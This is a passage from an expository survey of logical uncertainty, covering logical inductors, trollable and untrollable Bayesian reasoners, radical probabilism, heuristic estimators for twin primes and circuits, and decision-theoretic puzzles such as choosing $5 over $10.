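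Two people whose inductors price C at 99 cents and 1 cent might want to split the difference. They can agree on 50 cents for C, since some logical inductor has that final price, but they can't safely average all their prices. Sam Eisenstat asked whether such an average is always a logical inductor, and *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample. Take a weak inductor and, for each day, a sentence that amounts to "the weak inductor's price for this sentence today is below 50 cents". The weak inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. A stronger inductor, built to resist slower traders that have time to calculate the weak one's prices, learns to price the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near $0. The averages are therefore near 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. A trader who buys at 75 and sells at 25 gains about 25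 cents each time.

*Universal Inductors* considers how large the disagreement can be overall. Its logical inductors start without any axioms and give probabilities to infinite strings of bits. The post asks whether one inductor's final probability must be at least some fixed fraction of another's, with the same fraction for every finite string, however long. It leaves the question open.

Anyone who believes C will consider a final price of 99% more accurate than 1%, but that judgement comes from their own confidence in C, which they could have given the inductor by adding C to its axioms. Coherence doesn't settle which price is better either. Mercier and colleagues describe a coherent assignment that goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. C gets probability 1 if it is at the top of the list and 0 if its negation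 is. A program can approach these probabilities in the limit, just as LIA's prices approach theirs, but the order of the list determines which probability C gets. In LIA, the final price of C may similarly depend on the order of the traders.

One could instead judge final prices by their effect on other beliefs. By that standard, the difference between the 99% inductor and the 1% inductor matters less than it seems, because both inductors' prices for each particular case of C approach 100%. They assign different prices only to C and to other sentences that Peano arithmetic can't settle. Someone who only cares about calculations that finish has little reason to prefer one inductor to the other.

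### A bet that never pays

Even if C is true, nobody who bought a share in it ever collects $1. The trader who buys C as its price falls becomes rich only in some of the plausible worlds. Why should winnings that nobody can collect count against a reasoner?

An old answer is that the bets are hypothetical, and naming odds is just a way to state how strongly you believe something. *Probably a discovery* (2011) discusses Laplace, who put the odds on one of his results at 11,000 to 1, although nobody was likely to settle the matter in his lifetime. This view explains what a price of 99 cents means, but not why a price of 1 cent would be wrong.

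A better answer, as with the coin tosses that no proof reported, is that the reasoner can't tell in advance which sentences will stay unsettled, so she could lose real money by letting their prices sink towards 0. That is a reason to avoid extreme prices, but not to prefer any particular price in between.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, redesign the bet so that it can pay. A ticket on "Bob will die" can pay $1 when he dies. A ticket on "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately, and the holder must return the dollar if Bob dies. A bet on C could work the same way, with the dollar going back if anyone finds a contradiction. Sentences that mix "for every" and "there is" fit neither scheme. Valuing them on day t by checking only the numbers up to t can give the wrong value. For example, "there is a number at least as large as every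 number" is false, but it is always true among the numbers up to t, because of t itself, so the ticket would be worth $1 every day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule of this sort gives the right value in the limit for all sentences.

One proposal has traders bet on a sentence through a game adapted from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. One player, the Verifier, holds a share in the sentence, and the other, the Falsifier, holds a share in its negation. When the sentence begins with "there is", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers, at least one of which is supposed to work. When it begins with "for every", the Falsifier names numbers for which it is supposed to fail. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every x there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are both prime. If the Falsifier names 1,000, the Verifier's share becomes a share in "there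 is a twin prime pair above 1,000". The Verifier can then name 1,019, and the share pays $1 because 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. The bet pays without anyone proving or refuting the conjecture. The price of a share is what traders will pay to play the Verifier's side.

They count it as an advantage that their market has no special place for a theory such as Peano arithmetic. They object that logical induction takes a formal theory for granted and can't explain why we should trust it, whereas in their market one could say that a theory deserves trust if trading on it makes money. They also complain that logical induction establishes no relationship between P(x) and "there is an x such that P(x)". That is too strong, because any particular case of P(x) provably implies the existential sentence, so a logical inductor's final price for the existential sentence can't be lower than its final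 price for that case. It does lack Gaifman's stronger link, but no computable method can have that for every sentence.

Their main theorem states that the price of a sentence approaches $1 if the sentence is what they call constructively true, meaning that some computable strategy for the Verifier beats every computable strategy for the Falsifier. C is constructively true because no number the Falsifier names is a proof of a contradiction. Some true sentences are not constructively true. For example, for every program there is a number of steps by which it has halted if it ever will, but no computable strategy can choose that number for every program, because such a strategy would solve the halting problem. The theorem gives no price for sentences that are neither constructively true nor constructively false, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge as a weakness.

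If the theorem held, their market would become certain of C, which a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic cannot do. But the sentence H shows that, if a program computes the prices, the theorem conflicts with another of their results, that all prices converge. If H is true, the Verifier can win by naming the first settled day and, for each earlier day, a later day by which the price had moved more than 10 cents. If H is false, the Falsifier can win against any days the Verifier names. Both strategies are computable, since a program can contain the first settled day, say day 700, as a constant. By the theorem, the price of H should therefore approach $1 if H is true and $0 if it is false. But after day 700 the price stays within 10 cents of its value that day, which was below 50 cents if H is true and at least 50 cents if it is false.

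The gap seems to be in the rule that lets players pass for as long as they like. The rule gives slow strategies time to finish, but it also means that someone who holds a share in a true universal claim may never collect, because the share pays only after the other side has named some numbers, and the other side can pass forever. A deadline for moves would force the payment. But it would also stop traders from holding a share until its price rises, and the proof that prices converge depends on a trader who does that.

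## Other accounts of belief in unproved claims

A logical inductor does not revise its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, though the theorem works well on single logical facts, as the example of the cone formula showed. Abram Demski tried to design a reasoner who would use it for all logical facts. She would start with a probability for every sentence, and each time someone proved a theorem she would condition on it. In 2016 he found that anyone who chooses which proofs she sees can raise or lower her probabilities almost as they like.

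### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to each of two sentences, A and B, and treats them as independent, so that each of the four combinations of true and false has probability 1/4. Someone then proves that B implies A. This rules out the combination in which B is true and A is false, and B is true in only one of the remaining three, so its probability falls to 1/3. A second proof, that B implies another independent sentence with probability 1/2, lowers it to 1/5. Each such proof halves the odds of B, so after k proofs its probability is 1/(1 + 2^k), which is 1/1,025 after ten proofs and less than one in a million after twenty.

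A fall like the first one can be reasonable. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who learns this and finds it incredible may well trust the axiom less.

Updating on a proof of "B implies A" goes wrong when A is a theorem that the reasoner hasn't recognised. "B implies A" is then provable for any B, so the proof is no evidence about B, but she lowers her probability for B anyway. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that there is always another such theorem. The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. Suppose that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given B. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given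 B. A program can calculate these probabilities, so it could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. Therefore some theorem T has a probability of at most 1/2 given B. Showing her the proof of "B implies T" at least halves the odds on B. A program can still calculate her new probabilities, so the argument applies again and yields another theorem. Applying the same method to B's negation raises the probability of B.

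The assumptions are only that a program can calculate her probabilities, that they respect "and", "or" and "not", and that she gives no theorem a probability of 0. B can be any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, including a theorem that has not been proved yet. The manipulator, whom Demski calls a troll, never shows her anything false. Demski had proposed that she condition on "T is provable" instead of on T, but he found that a troll could still manipulate her beliefs about a wide range of sentences.

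Demski was less worried about trolls than about a reasoner who misleads herself, since she also chooses which proofs to look for next. One reader pointed out that if a proof of "B implies something" were always followed by a proof of "not-B implies something", their effects would roughly cancel. That is true, but proofs aren't guaranteed to arrive in that order.

Someone at MIRI suggested that she should allow for how the proofs were chosen. If you know that someone is showing you only the blue balls from a ball pit, you don't conclude that the pit is mostly blue. Demski had no good way to model this selection. His follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy, which rules out some ways of avoiding it. A thousand proofs that each cut the odds by only 1% would together cut them by a factor of more than 20,000, so the troll doesn't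 need to find proofs that halve the odds.

Logical inductors are safe from endless manipulation of this kind, because their prices converge whatever order the proofs arrive in. Demski still had a reason to want reasoners to follow Bayes' theorem. A reasoner who plans in advance how to respond to a proof will, judging by her current beliefs, choose to condition on it. If she then responds differently, she would have wanted beforehand to reprogram herself. He therefore saw a conflict, since a reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem is easier to mislead, but one who doesn't will want to modify herself. He soon became less sure of the assumptions behind this, and in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016) he called the logic of provability he had imposed on the reasoner a highly questionable model of bounded rationality.

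### Eisenstat's lottery

In January 2018 Demski announced that Sam Eisenstat had found a Bayesian reasoner that cannot be trolled. *An Untrollable Mathematician* gives the construction, and *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* explains it in drawings.

It starts by giving every sentence a fixed positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A hypothetical lottery then draws sentences one after another, each with a chance equal to its weight, and discards any that contradicts those already kept under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If the lottery runs forever, it will eventually keep either any given sentence B or its negation. The reasoner's starting probability for B is the chance that the lottery keeps B.

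Demski had used a similar lottery in 2012. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the reasoner sees theorems proved. If T is the fifth, she conditions on "the fifth sentence on the list is T", which carries more information than "T is true".

This small change defeats the troll. The first reasoner deleted part of B's weight when she learned that "B implies A" was true. Eisenstat's reasoner learns instead that "B implies A" was drawn fifth, and she assumes that the lottery continues from the sixth draw, with one more sentence that later draws must not contradict. As long as B is unsettled, it could be drawn next, so its probability can't be lower than its weight. Its negation could also be drawn next, so B's probability can't be higher than 1 minus the negation's weight. If B and its negation each have a weight of 1%, the probability of B stays between 1% and 99%,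 however many proofs the troll shows her. Each new implication creates another way for B to fail, because a draw of "not A" now rules B out. But all these ways together can have a weight of at most 98%, so B keeps at least a 1% chance of being drawn next while it is unsettled.

Her beliefs also converge. Take a finite collection of sentences that includes B and has a total weight of 99.99%. The sentences outside it have a total weight of 0.01% and B has a weight of 1%, so there is a 99% chance that the lottery draws B before any of them. (If it has to discard B, earlier draws have already settled B.) The sentences in the collection can be true or false in only finitely many combinations, so after some day no proof rules out any more combinations. From then on, a theorem that links B to a sentence outside the collection makes little difference, because the lottery will almost certainly have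 settled B before it draws that sentence. A large enough collection makes the remaining changes in her belief in B as small as you like.

The limit depends only on which sentences people eventually prove, not on the order of the proofs. If they eventually prove every theorem, the limit is fully coherent. A program can calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time. None of this contradicts the 2016 theorem, which is about reasoners who condition on a sentence, or on its provability, and ignore when it was announced.

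### What the lottery gives up

The protection is much weaker for most sentences than for B. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. A reader of the illustrated version objected that for any threshold, however small, all but finitely many sentences can swing across nearly the whole range. This is especially awkward for an endless list of similar claims, such as one for each digit of π, because the weights must protect the first few dozen and not the rest, with no good reason for the difference.

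Eisenstat's reasoner is also a poor learner. She assumes that every future announcement will come from the same fixed lottery, whatever the past announcements looked like. If a troll has shown her a thousand carefully selected theorems, she still expects the next one to be an ordinary random draw. Unlike logical induction, the lottery gives her no way to treat a long record of digits of π as evidence about the next one, so her probability for a new digit depends mostly on the weights chosen at the start. She also can't learn to trust a program whose every checked output has been true, as logical inductors do.

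A third drawback is that running the lottery requires checking whether its draws contradict each other, and no known method does this quickly for complicated combinations of "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat's reasoner is in effect omniscient about such combinations, although people are often unsure about them.

Alexander Appel tried to add learning in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018). Alongside the lottery, Appel's version keeps a pool of small programs, each encoding a rule about which lists of theorems are acceptable. One rule requires consistency with "and", "or" and "not". Another rejects any list that contains both an output of some program M and that output's negation, which amounts to trusting M. The reasoner throws out any rule that takes too long to check, rejects the theorems already announced, or rejects both a sentence and its negation as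 the next item. If the surviving rules disagree about the next sentence, their weights determine its probability. A correct rule should survive forever while its opponents are thrown out, so it should gradually come to dominate.

Appel presented most of this as a sketch and soon found a difficulty with it. A rule can hold for a long time and then rule out both possible next sentences, so the reasoner discards it. Because the reasoner can foresee this, she comes to expect that a rule which has always held will one day fail, even when the rule is true of all mathematics. Appel also saw no easy way to combine the scheme with predicting ordinary sequences of observations.

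Eisenstat's result shows that a computable Bayesian can avoid being trolled, a question Demski had left open. But it does not give the Bayesian the learning ability that makes logical induction attractive. Demski wrote in 2018 that logical induction was "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

### Changing one's mind without Bayes' theorem

The other way to resolve Demski's conflict is to deny that a rational reasoner has to follow Bayes' theorem when she changes her mind. In a talk in June 2020, Demski presented this as a lesson of logical induction that he wished more people had learned. He called the position radical probabilism, a name he took from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had reached it decades earlier without any interest in logical uncertainty.

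The usual argument for revising beliefs by Bayes' theorem is another Dutch book. Suppose a bookie knows that when you learn A, you will change your probability of B to something other than your present probability of B given A. He can then sell you one set of bets today and another after you learn A, and be sure of a profit. Demski objects that the bookie needs to know in advance how you will revise your belief. Someone who spends a month thinking about a conjecture doesn't know beforehand what she will believe at the end, and a bookie who knows no more than she does can't prepare his bets. So the argument shows only that if you can tell in advance how you will revise a belief, you should revise it by Bayes' theorem.

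Any reasoner a computer can run follows some formula, and its results can be predicted only by doing enough computation. So although a logical inductor runs a fixed program, it can't finish next year's calculations today.

This freedom has a limit. Suppose a reasoner gives B a probability of 60% today but expects it, on average, to be 70% in a month. A bookie buys a ticket on B from her for 60 cents and sells her, for 70 cents, a promise to pay her whatever her price for B is in a month. A month later, he sells the ticket back to her at that price, which is what he owes her on the promise, and keeps 10 cents however she has changed her mind. So her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, although she may have no idea whether it will rise or fall.

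Radical probabilists also require beliefs to settle down eventually, and ordinary Bayesians can violate this even when predicting coin tosses. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time and that it lands heads 2/3 of the time, and starts with probability 1/2 on each. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, her probabilities return to 1/2, and the next toss raises one of them to 2/3. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, so her beliefs never stop jumping by 1/6. A sensible person would notice that these jumps always reverse and would stop making them. Bayes' theorem does not allow this, because it requires each toss to change her odds by the same factor, however many tosses she has already seen.

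A Bayesian can answer that she chose bad hypotheses. If she allows for every possible bias, she will converge on the fair coin. But suppose the coin then lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times, and so on. Her estimate of the bias swings back and forth again, and she has to add a hypothesis about runs. Demski concedes that it is an open question whether some set of hypotheses would make further additions unnecessary for coins. For logic, his 2016 theorem shows that no computable set of starting probabilities would be enough if she conditions only on the theorems themselves.

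Radical probabilism defends what logical inductors do more than it offers an alternative to them. By itself, it constrains how beliefs change but doesn't explain where the changes should come from. Logical induction gives one detailed answer. Demski had hoped that radical probabilism would lead to new practical methods of reasoning that break Bayes' theorem, but in 2020 he admitted that he had none to offer.

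He did recommend an existing device called virtual evidence, which lets a person use a judgement she can't break down into observations. Suppose you think the odds that a large number is prime are 1 to 9. A colleague reports that the result of her calculation is four times as likely if the number is prime as if it is composite. You multiply the odds by four and get 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, without knowing anything else about the calculation. You can multiply factors from several independent sources in any order. But virtual evidence doesn't provide a way to work out the factors, so someone still has to supply them.

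### Estimates from arguments that are not proofs

Number theorists often make confident estimates using arguments that fall well short of proof. A reasoner who learns only from proofs and track records cannot use these arguments directly. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center ask what rules such arguments follow. Their main example is estimating the number of twin primes.

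A number chosen at random between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is the number two above it. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are prime. But if you know nothing about how two events are related, the natural guess is the product of their probabilities, which here is 1/(ln N)². Christiano and colleagues call this guess the presumption of independence. It predicts about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N, which is about 5,200 for N = 1,000,000.

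The guess can be revised. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If the two numbers were independent, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. But x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which has a chance of 1/3, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The correction for 5 is 15/16, and those for larger primes approach 1. Together, all these corrections, including the doubling, raise the original estimate by about 32%, to roughly 6,900. The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because small numbers are prime more often than numbers near a million. If you use 1/ln x for each x instead of 1/ln N for all of them, you get about 8,250.

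As N grows, the predicted number of pairs grows without limit, so the argument gives a probability of 100% to the twin prime conjecture, which says there are infinitely many such pairs. But it would also give 100% to the claim that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring numbers are both prime, until someone noticed that one of any two neighbours is even. The 100% accounts for the possibility of bad luck, but not for the possibility that someone has missed a connection between the numbers in a pair.

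Fermat's last theorem shows both kinds of revision. The presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that two positive fourth powers add up to another fourth power. Checking a few small cases lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution can be scaled up to give others, so solutions come in clusters, and allowing for this lowers the chance to 1.4%. Two more corrections raise it to 2.2%, and further checking brings it close to zero. For cubes, the first estimate is that solutions certainly exist but are very rare, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which had a 5% chance of happening and so was only weak evidence against the estimate. But a formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate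 drops from 100% to 0%.

The presumption of independence has had successes that might surprise a cautious person. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three positive fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The method predicts infinitely many exceptions, spread very thinly, and mathematicians found some in 1988.

### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, a fast program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. With no arguments it returns a default, and each new argument may change the answer. A proof checker, by comparison, takes a claim and a supposed proof and either accepts the proof or gives no verdict.

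They list six properties it should have. Its estimate of a constant must be that constant. Its estimates must be linear, so that its estimate of X + Y is the sum of its estimates of X and Y. It must respect proofs, which means that for any proof that X is at least 0, some argument keeps its estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments it receives. Irrelevant arguments must not change its estimates. Repeating or reordering arguments must not change them either. Finally, if no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of X times Y must be the product of its estimates of X and Y.

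These six properties are hard to satisfy together. Suppose an estimator always takes the midpoint of the range proved for a quantity. Let A and B each be either 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives 1/2 to all four. But exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0, so they sum to 1, while the estimates sum to 2. A good estimator would give each of them 1/4. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

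To make the problem more manageable, they propose starting with logic circuits, which combine input bits through gates such as "and" and "or". The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. One method works through the circuit from top to bottom, treating the two inputs of every gate as independent. On a small circuit with three inputs, this gives 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. Their best remedy accepts advice about which correlations to track, but they consider it inadequate because it can return estimates below 0 or above 1.

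Even a perfect estimator would sometimes become less accurate after receiving a valid argument. For example, if three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, a reasonable estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error. Someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them, just as a troll finds misleading theorems. For well-understood cases such as the twin primes, Christiano and colleagues therefore want some way of writing out the standard argument that keeps the estimate close to the standard answer, however many misleading arguments an opponent adds.

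### Why logical induction does not serve this purpose

Christiano and colleagues briefly discuss logical induction and earlier ways of assigning probabilities to sentences. They think this work has focused on coherence and on learning from examples, where a reasoner who has seen the first n − 1 cases of a pattern eventually predicts the nth. The argument about twin primes would not by itself lead a logical inductor to assign the conjecture a higher probability. The inductor could learn over time that arguments of this kind tend to make good predictions, and trust them for that reason. Christiano and colleagues, who want to know what a successful learner has learned, point out that mathematicians also trust these arguments because the arguments keep working.

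This is a fair description of a gap, although it doesn't show that logical induction gets anything wrong. LIA has no input for arguments. A trader could bet according to the presumption of independence and make money on claims about the number of primes in various ranges, which computers can check. But the criterion implies nothing about when that trader would start to affect LIA's probabilities.

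Christiano and colleagues also want an estimate to reveal *why* a claim is true. If a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, that is stronger evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than most heuristic arguments could provide, but a circuit deliberately scrambled to hide how it works would give the same evidence. A short proof would identify the feature that makes the circuit output 1, and they think a good heuristic argument could do this too, without providing certainty. They admit that they can't precisely define the difference between such an argument and testing the circuit on samples. Requiring the estimator to avoid randomness doesn't capture it, because a program could test the circuit on a fixed list of random-looking inputs, which would reveal just as little about its structure.

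They are interested in a very strong conjecture, that every true mathematical sentence has an argument of this kind that makes it plausible. Later work calls a version of this the no-coincidence principle. If it is false, some patterns in mathematics hold without any explanation that could be given to an estimator, and an estimator that relies on explanations would keep underestimating their probability. A logical inductor would not have this problem with a pattern whose cases people can check, because it doesn't need an explanation of the pattern.

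### Errors that an estimator should not foresee

Two works from 2024 continued the project. One is a chapter of Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* on what he calls deductive estimation. It focuses on logic circuits and on two of the properties, linearity and respect for proofs. The aim is a single framework for a very large class of arguments, instead of the separate heuristics that mathematicians use for particular problems.

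*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a new requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This is modeled on a standard law of probability, which says that the average of what you expect to believe after learning more must equal what you believe now. Suppose an estimator has been given only the basic argument about twin primes and estimates that there are 5,200 pairs below a million. Its later output is also a mathematical quantity, so it can estimate what that output will be once it is given the arguments about odd numbers and multiples of 3. If it answers 6,900, it predicts that its present estimate is about 1,700 too low, and it should already have raised that estimate.

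This requirement is close to the rule that radical probabilists derive from bets, and logical inductors' trust in their own later prices is a version of it. The original six properties don't obviously include it, because they describe how estimates of different quantities should fit together given one set of arguments, while this requirement concerns estimates made from different sets of arguments. It is still a goal, and stating it doesn't provide an estimator that meets it.

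### Judging estimates by their average error

Vanessa Kosoy and Appel took a different approach in 2016, using what they call optimal polynomial-time estimators. Questions are drawn at random from a known source, and an estimator is judged by its average error, usually the squared error. Suppose each question is whether some digit of π that nobody can calculate in time is a 7, and that a tenth of the answers are yes. An estimator that always says 10% has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², which is 0.09. Always saying 50% gives 0.25, and always saying 95% gives about 0.81. This gives a reason to prefer 10% to 95% that doesn't involve bookies. Roughly, an estimator is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time estimator has an appreciably smaller average error as the questions get larger.

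An optimal estimator can't have errors that a fast program could predict on a sizeable share of the questions. Suppose the estimator gives every question a 10% chance of yes, but a fast program picks out a group in which 30% of the answers are yes. Changing the estimate to 30% for that group would reduce the average squared error there from 0.25 to 0.21, so the original estimator was not optimal. In this setting, the principle in the 2024 paper follows from the definition of an optimal estimator.

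One drawback is that the standard depends on where the questions come from, so two sources that produce the same questions with different frequencies can have different optimal estimators. Because the standard measures average performance, an optimal estimator can also give an absurd answer to a rare question, or to a single conjecture that matters a great deal to somebody.

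## Using the beliefs to act and to direct thinking

A bettor wants probabilities so that she can decide which bets to take. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by probability. Garrabrant and colleagues define such averages for logical inductors, including for quantities that depend on unfinished calculations, and prove that they behave well in the long run. But Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that a program that applies the rule to a logical inductor's beliefs can keep choosing $5 over $10 forever.

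### Choosing 5 dollars over 10

Each day n, the program takes either $5 or $10 and keeps it. Let A_n be the amount it takes and U_n its payoff, scaled to A_n/10 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The program looks up two expected values on day n and follows this rule:

- take $5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10);
- otherwise take $10.

The program is deterministic, so what it does on day n is a mathematical fact, and the inductor assigns probabilities to sentences about it as it does to any other sentences.

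Garrabrant's inductor is a version of LIA with one extra trader that starts with most of the money. This trader bets that taking $5 leads to $5 and that taking $10 leads to nothing. Its bets are conditional, meaning each is cancelled if the program doesn't take the action it concerns. To make the second bet with ordinary shares, the trader can buy a share in "the program takes $10 and gets nothing" and sell a fraction of a share in "the program takes $10", choosing the fraction so that the trade costs nothing. If the program takes $5, both sentences are false, and the trader neither gains nor loses money.

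The trader's bets about taking $5 are accurate, and its bets about taking $10 are never settled, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bets the next day. The program takes $5 because the inductor's expected payoff for taking $10 is zero, and as long as the program takes $5, nothing corrects this belief.

A logical inductor can expect the program to get nothing if it takes $10, even though it is easy to prove that the program would get $10. The inductor learns this only in the sense that the price of "the program takes $10 and gets nothing" approaches zero. Suppose a share of that claim costs 0.09 cents and a share of "the program takes $10" costs 0.1 cents. Both prices are nearly right, but their ratio implies a 90% chance that taking $10 pays nothing. A trader who sells the 0.09-cent share gains at most 0.09 cents. If these prices shrink fast enough from day to day, the total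 gains stay small, and the criterion is satisfied.

In the comments on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Sam Eisenstat suggested a repair for this case. An inductor could obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly on every day, and price every sentence already proved at exactly $1. The ratio would then be correct. But this works only if someone can prove in time what each action leads to, and an inductor is most useful when such proofs aren't available.

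### What would follow from an impossibility

If the program always takes $5, the sentence "it takes $10 on day n" can be proved false. Asking what would happen if it took $10 is therefore a counterpossible question, one that supposes something logically impossible, like asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Anyone who chooses by a fixed procedure has to ask such a question about every option they will reject. For that reason, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) made these questions a central topic, under the name "logical counterfactuals".

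Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove that a logical inductor will answer such questions sensibly. Their theorem about conditional prices guarantees only that the prices meet the criterion with the condition B added to the axioms, and this rules out no prices when B is impossible. If B is "Fermat's last theorem is false", for example, then once the deductive process lists the theorem, B holds in no plausible world, so there is no such world in which a trader could make unlimited gains. Any prices then meet the criterion, including prices that make 1=2 certain given B.

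### Exploring at random

A natural remedy for the $5 mistake is to make the program try every action now and then. One reader suggested a milder fix, adding traders who would keep the price of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't be enough, because the misleading trader loses money only if the program sometimes takes the $10.

Garrabrant's version of exploration uses a small threshold, say 1%. The program takes $10 whenever the price of "it takes $10" is below 1 cent, and it does the same for $5. These sentences then behave like the sentences about their own prices that logical inductors learn to handle. If the price of "it takes $10" stayed below 1 cent, the sentence would always be true and traders would buy it, so the price can't stay that low. The program explores at times that no efficient trader can predict. The bets about $10 are now settled, the misleading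 trader loses its money, and the program eventually takes $10 at least 99% of the time. The remaining mistakes cost it about 5 cents a day on average.

Exploring is much more harmful if one of the options is a disaster. A program that takes a fatal action with probability 0.1% at each choice has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 choices. It could explore more and more rarely, for instance with probability 1/n on day n, which comes to about 14 explorations in a million days. But it can't cut back much faster, because, as Appel's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* points out, the 2016 results on conditional probabilities apply to an action only if its daily probabilities add up to infinity. With probability 1/n², they add up to about 1.6, and the program might explore once and never again.

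Exploration can also mislead the program, because an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Garrabrant changes the payoffs so that the program gets the amount it takes plus $100 times the inductor's price for "it takes $5". If it took $5 on 99% of days, and the price reflected this, the program would average about $104. If it took $10 on 99% of days, it would average about $11. But each day's price is a fixed number that the program can look up, and it is the same whether or not the program explores, because the inductor can't predict when that will happen. So whenever the program explores, it finds that taking $10 earns $5 more than taking $5 would have. It learns to take $10 nearly always, and averages about $11.

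This is a form of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down some extra money. Philosophers disagree about the puzzle, and some would say that the program is right to take the $10, because its choice can no longer affect the price. But the same mechanism can also undermine cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the program plays against an opponent that tries to imitate it, and both start by cooperating. The opponent can't predict the program's random defections, so the program gains from them and learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting.

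### Committing before the calculation

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns what a reasoner should do after calculating something. Suppose she calculates whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even, then chooses between taking $5 and $10. A powerful predictor that has not yet worked out the digit estimates how likely she is to take $5 if it is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays her up to $100 extra, in proportion to that estimate.

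If the digit is even, she gains nothing from the predictor's opinion of her, so she takes $10. If it is odd, she can't change what she would have done if it were even, so she takes $10 again. The predictor foresees this and pays nothing extra, so she gets $10 either way. She would do much better by taking $5 when the digit is even and $10 when it is odd. She would then get $5 if it is even and $110 if it is odd, an average of $57.50 if she considered the two equally likely.

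Before she calculates the digit, she would commit to this plan, and would rewrite her own program to do so if she could. Afterwards she would want to break it. Garrabrant takes this as a sign that something is wrong with her way of choosing. He also thinks such cases are common. People who have a secret often act as they would if they had none, even when this puts them at a disadvantage, because otherwise their behaviour would reveal it. Good poker players hide their cards in the same way.

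Updateless decision theory is a known answer for ordinary uncertainty. The reasoner goes back to the probabilities she had before she learned anything, uses them to choose the best complete plan, and then follows it. A logical inductor has no suitable initial probabilities to return to. On day 1, LIA gives a price of 0 to every sentence that its first trader doesn't trade, and its early probabilities for the trillionth digit may be just as useless. Universal inductors, which begin without axioms, were an attempt to supply better initial beliefs, but Garrabrant reports that they don't work for this purpose.

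It is also unclear how far back she should go. Few people would give up $5 over the third digit of π just because they once didn't know it was a 4. One later proposal would let her think about each question for a time proportional to its length. One trillion takes only 13 digits to write, so she could not calculate the trillionth digit in the time allowed and would keep to the plan. If the question were whether 206,892,346 is even, she would see the answer at once and take the $10.

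To do this, an inductor must be able to answer questions one at a time about what it would have believed earlier, and LIA can't. Its traders may look at the price of any sentence before trading in any other, so LIA has to find all the prices for a day together. The proposal sorts sentences by length and lets traders look only at the prices of sentences no longer than the one they are trading. Pricing one sentence then requires only a finite amount of work, even if traders bet on infinitely many sentences. The proposal leaves several technical problems unsolved, and nobody has shown that a reasoner built this way would choose well.

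### Testing promises instead of imagining consequences

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops counterpossible questions. In each round, a reasoner faces a finite set of options, chooses one, estimates the reward she will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options she didn't choose. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward.

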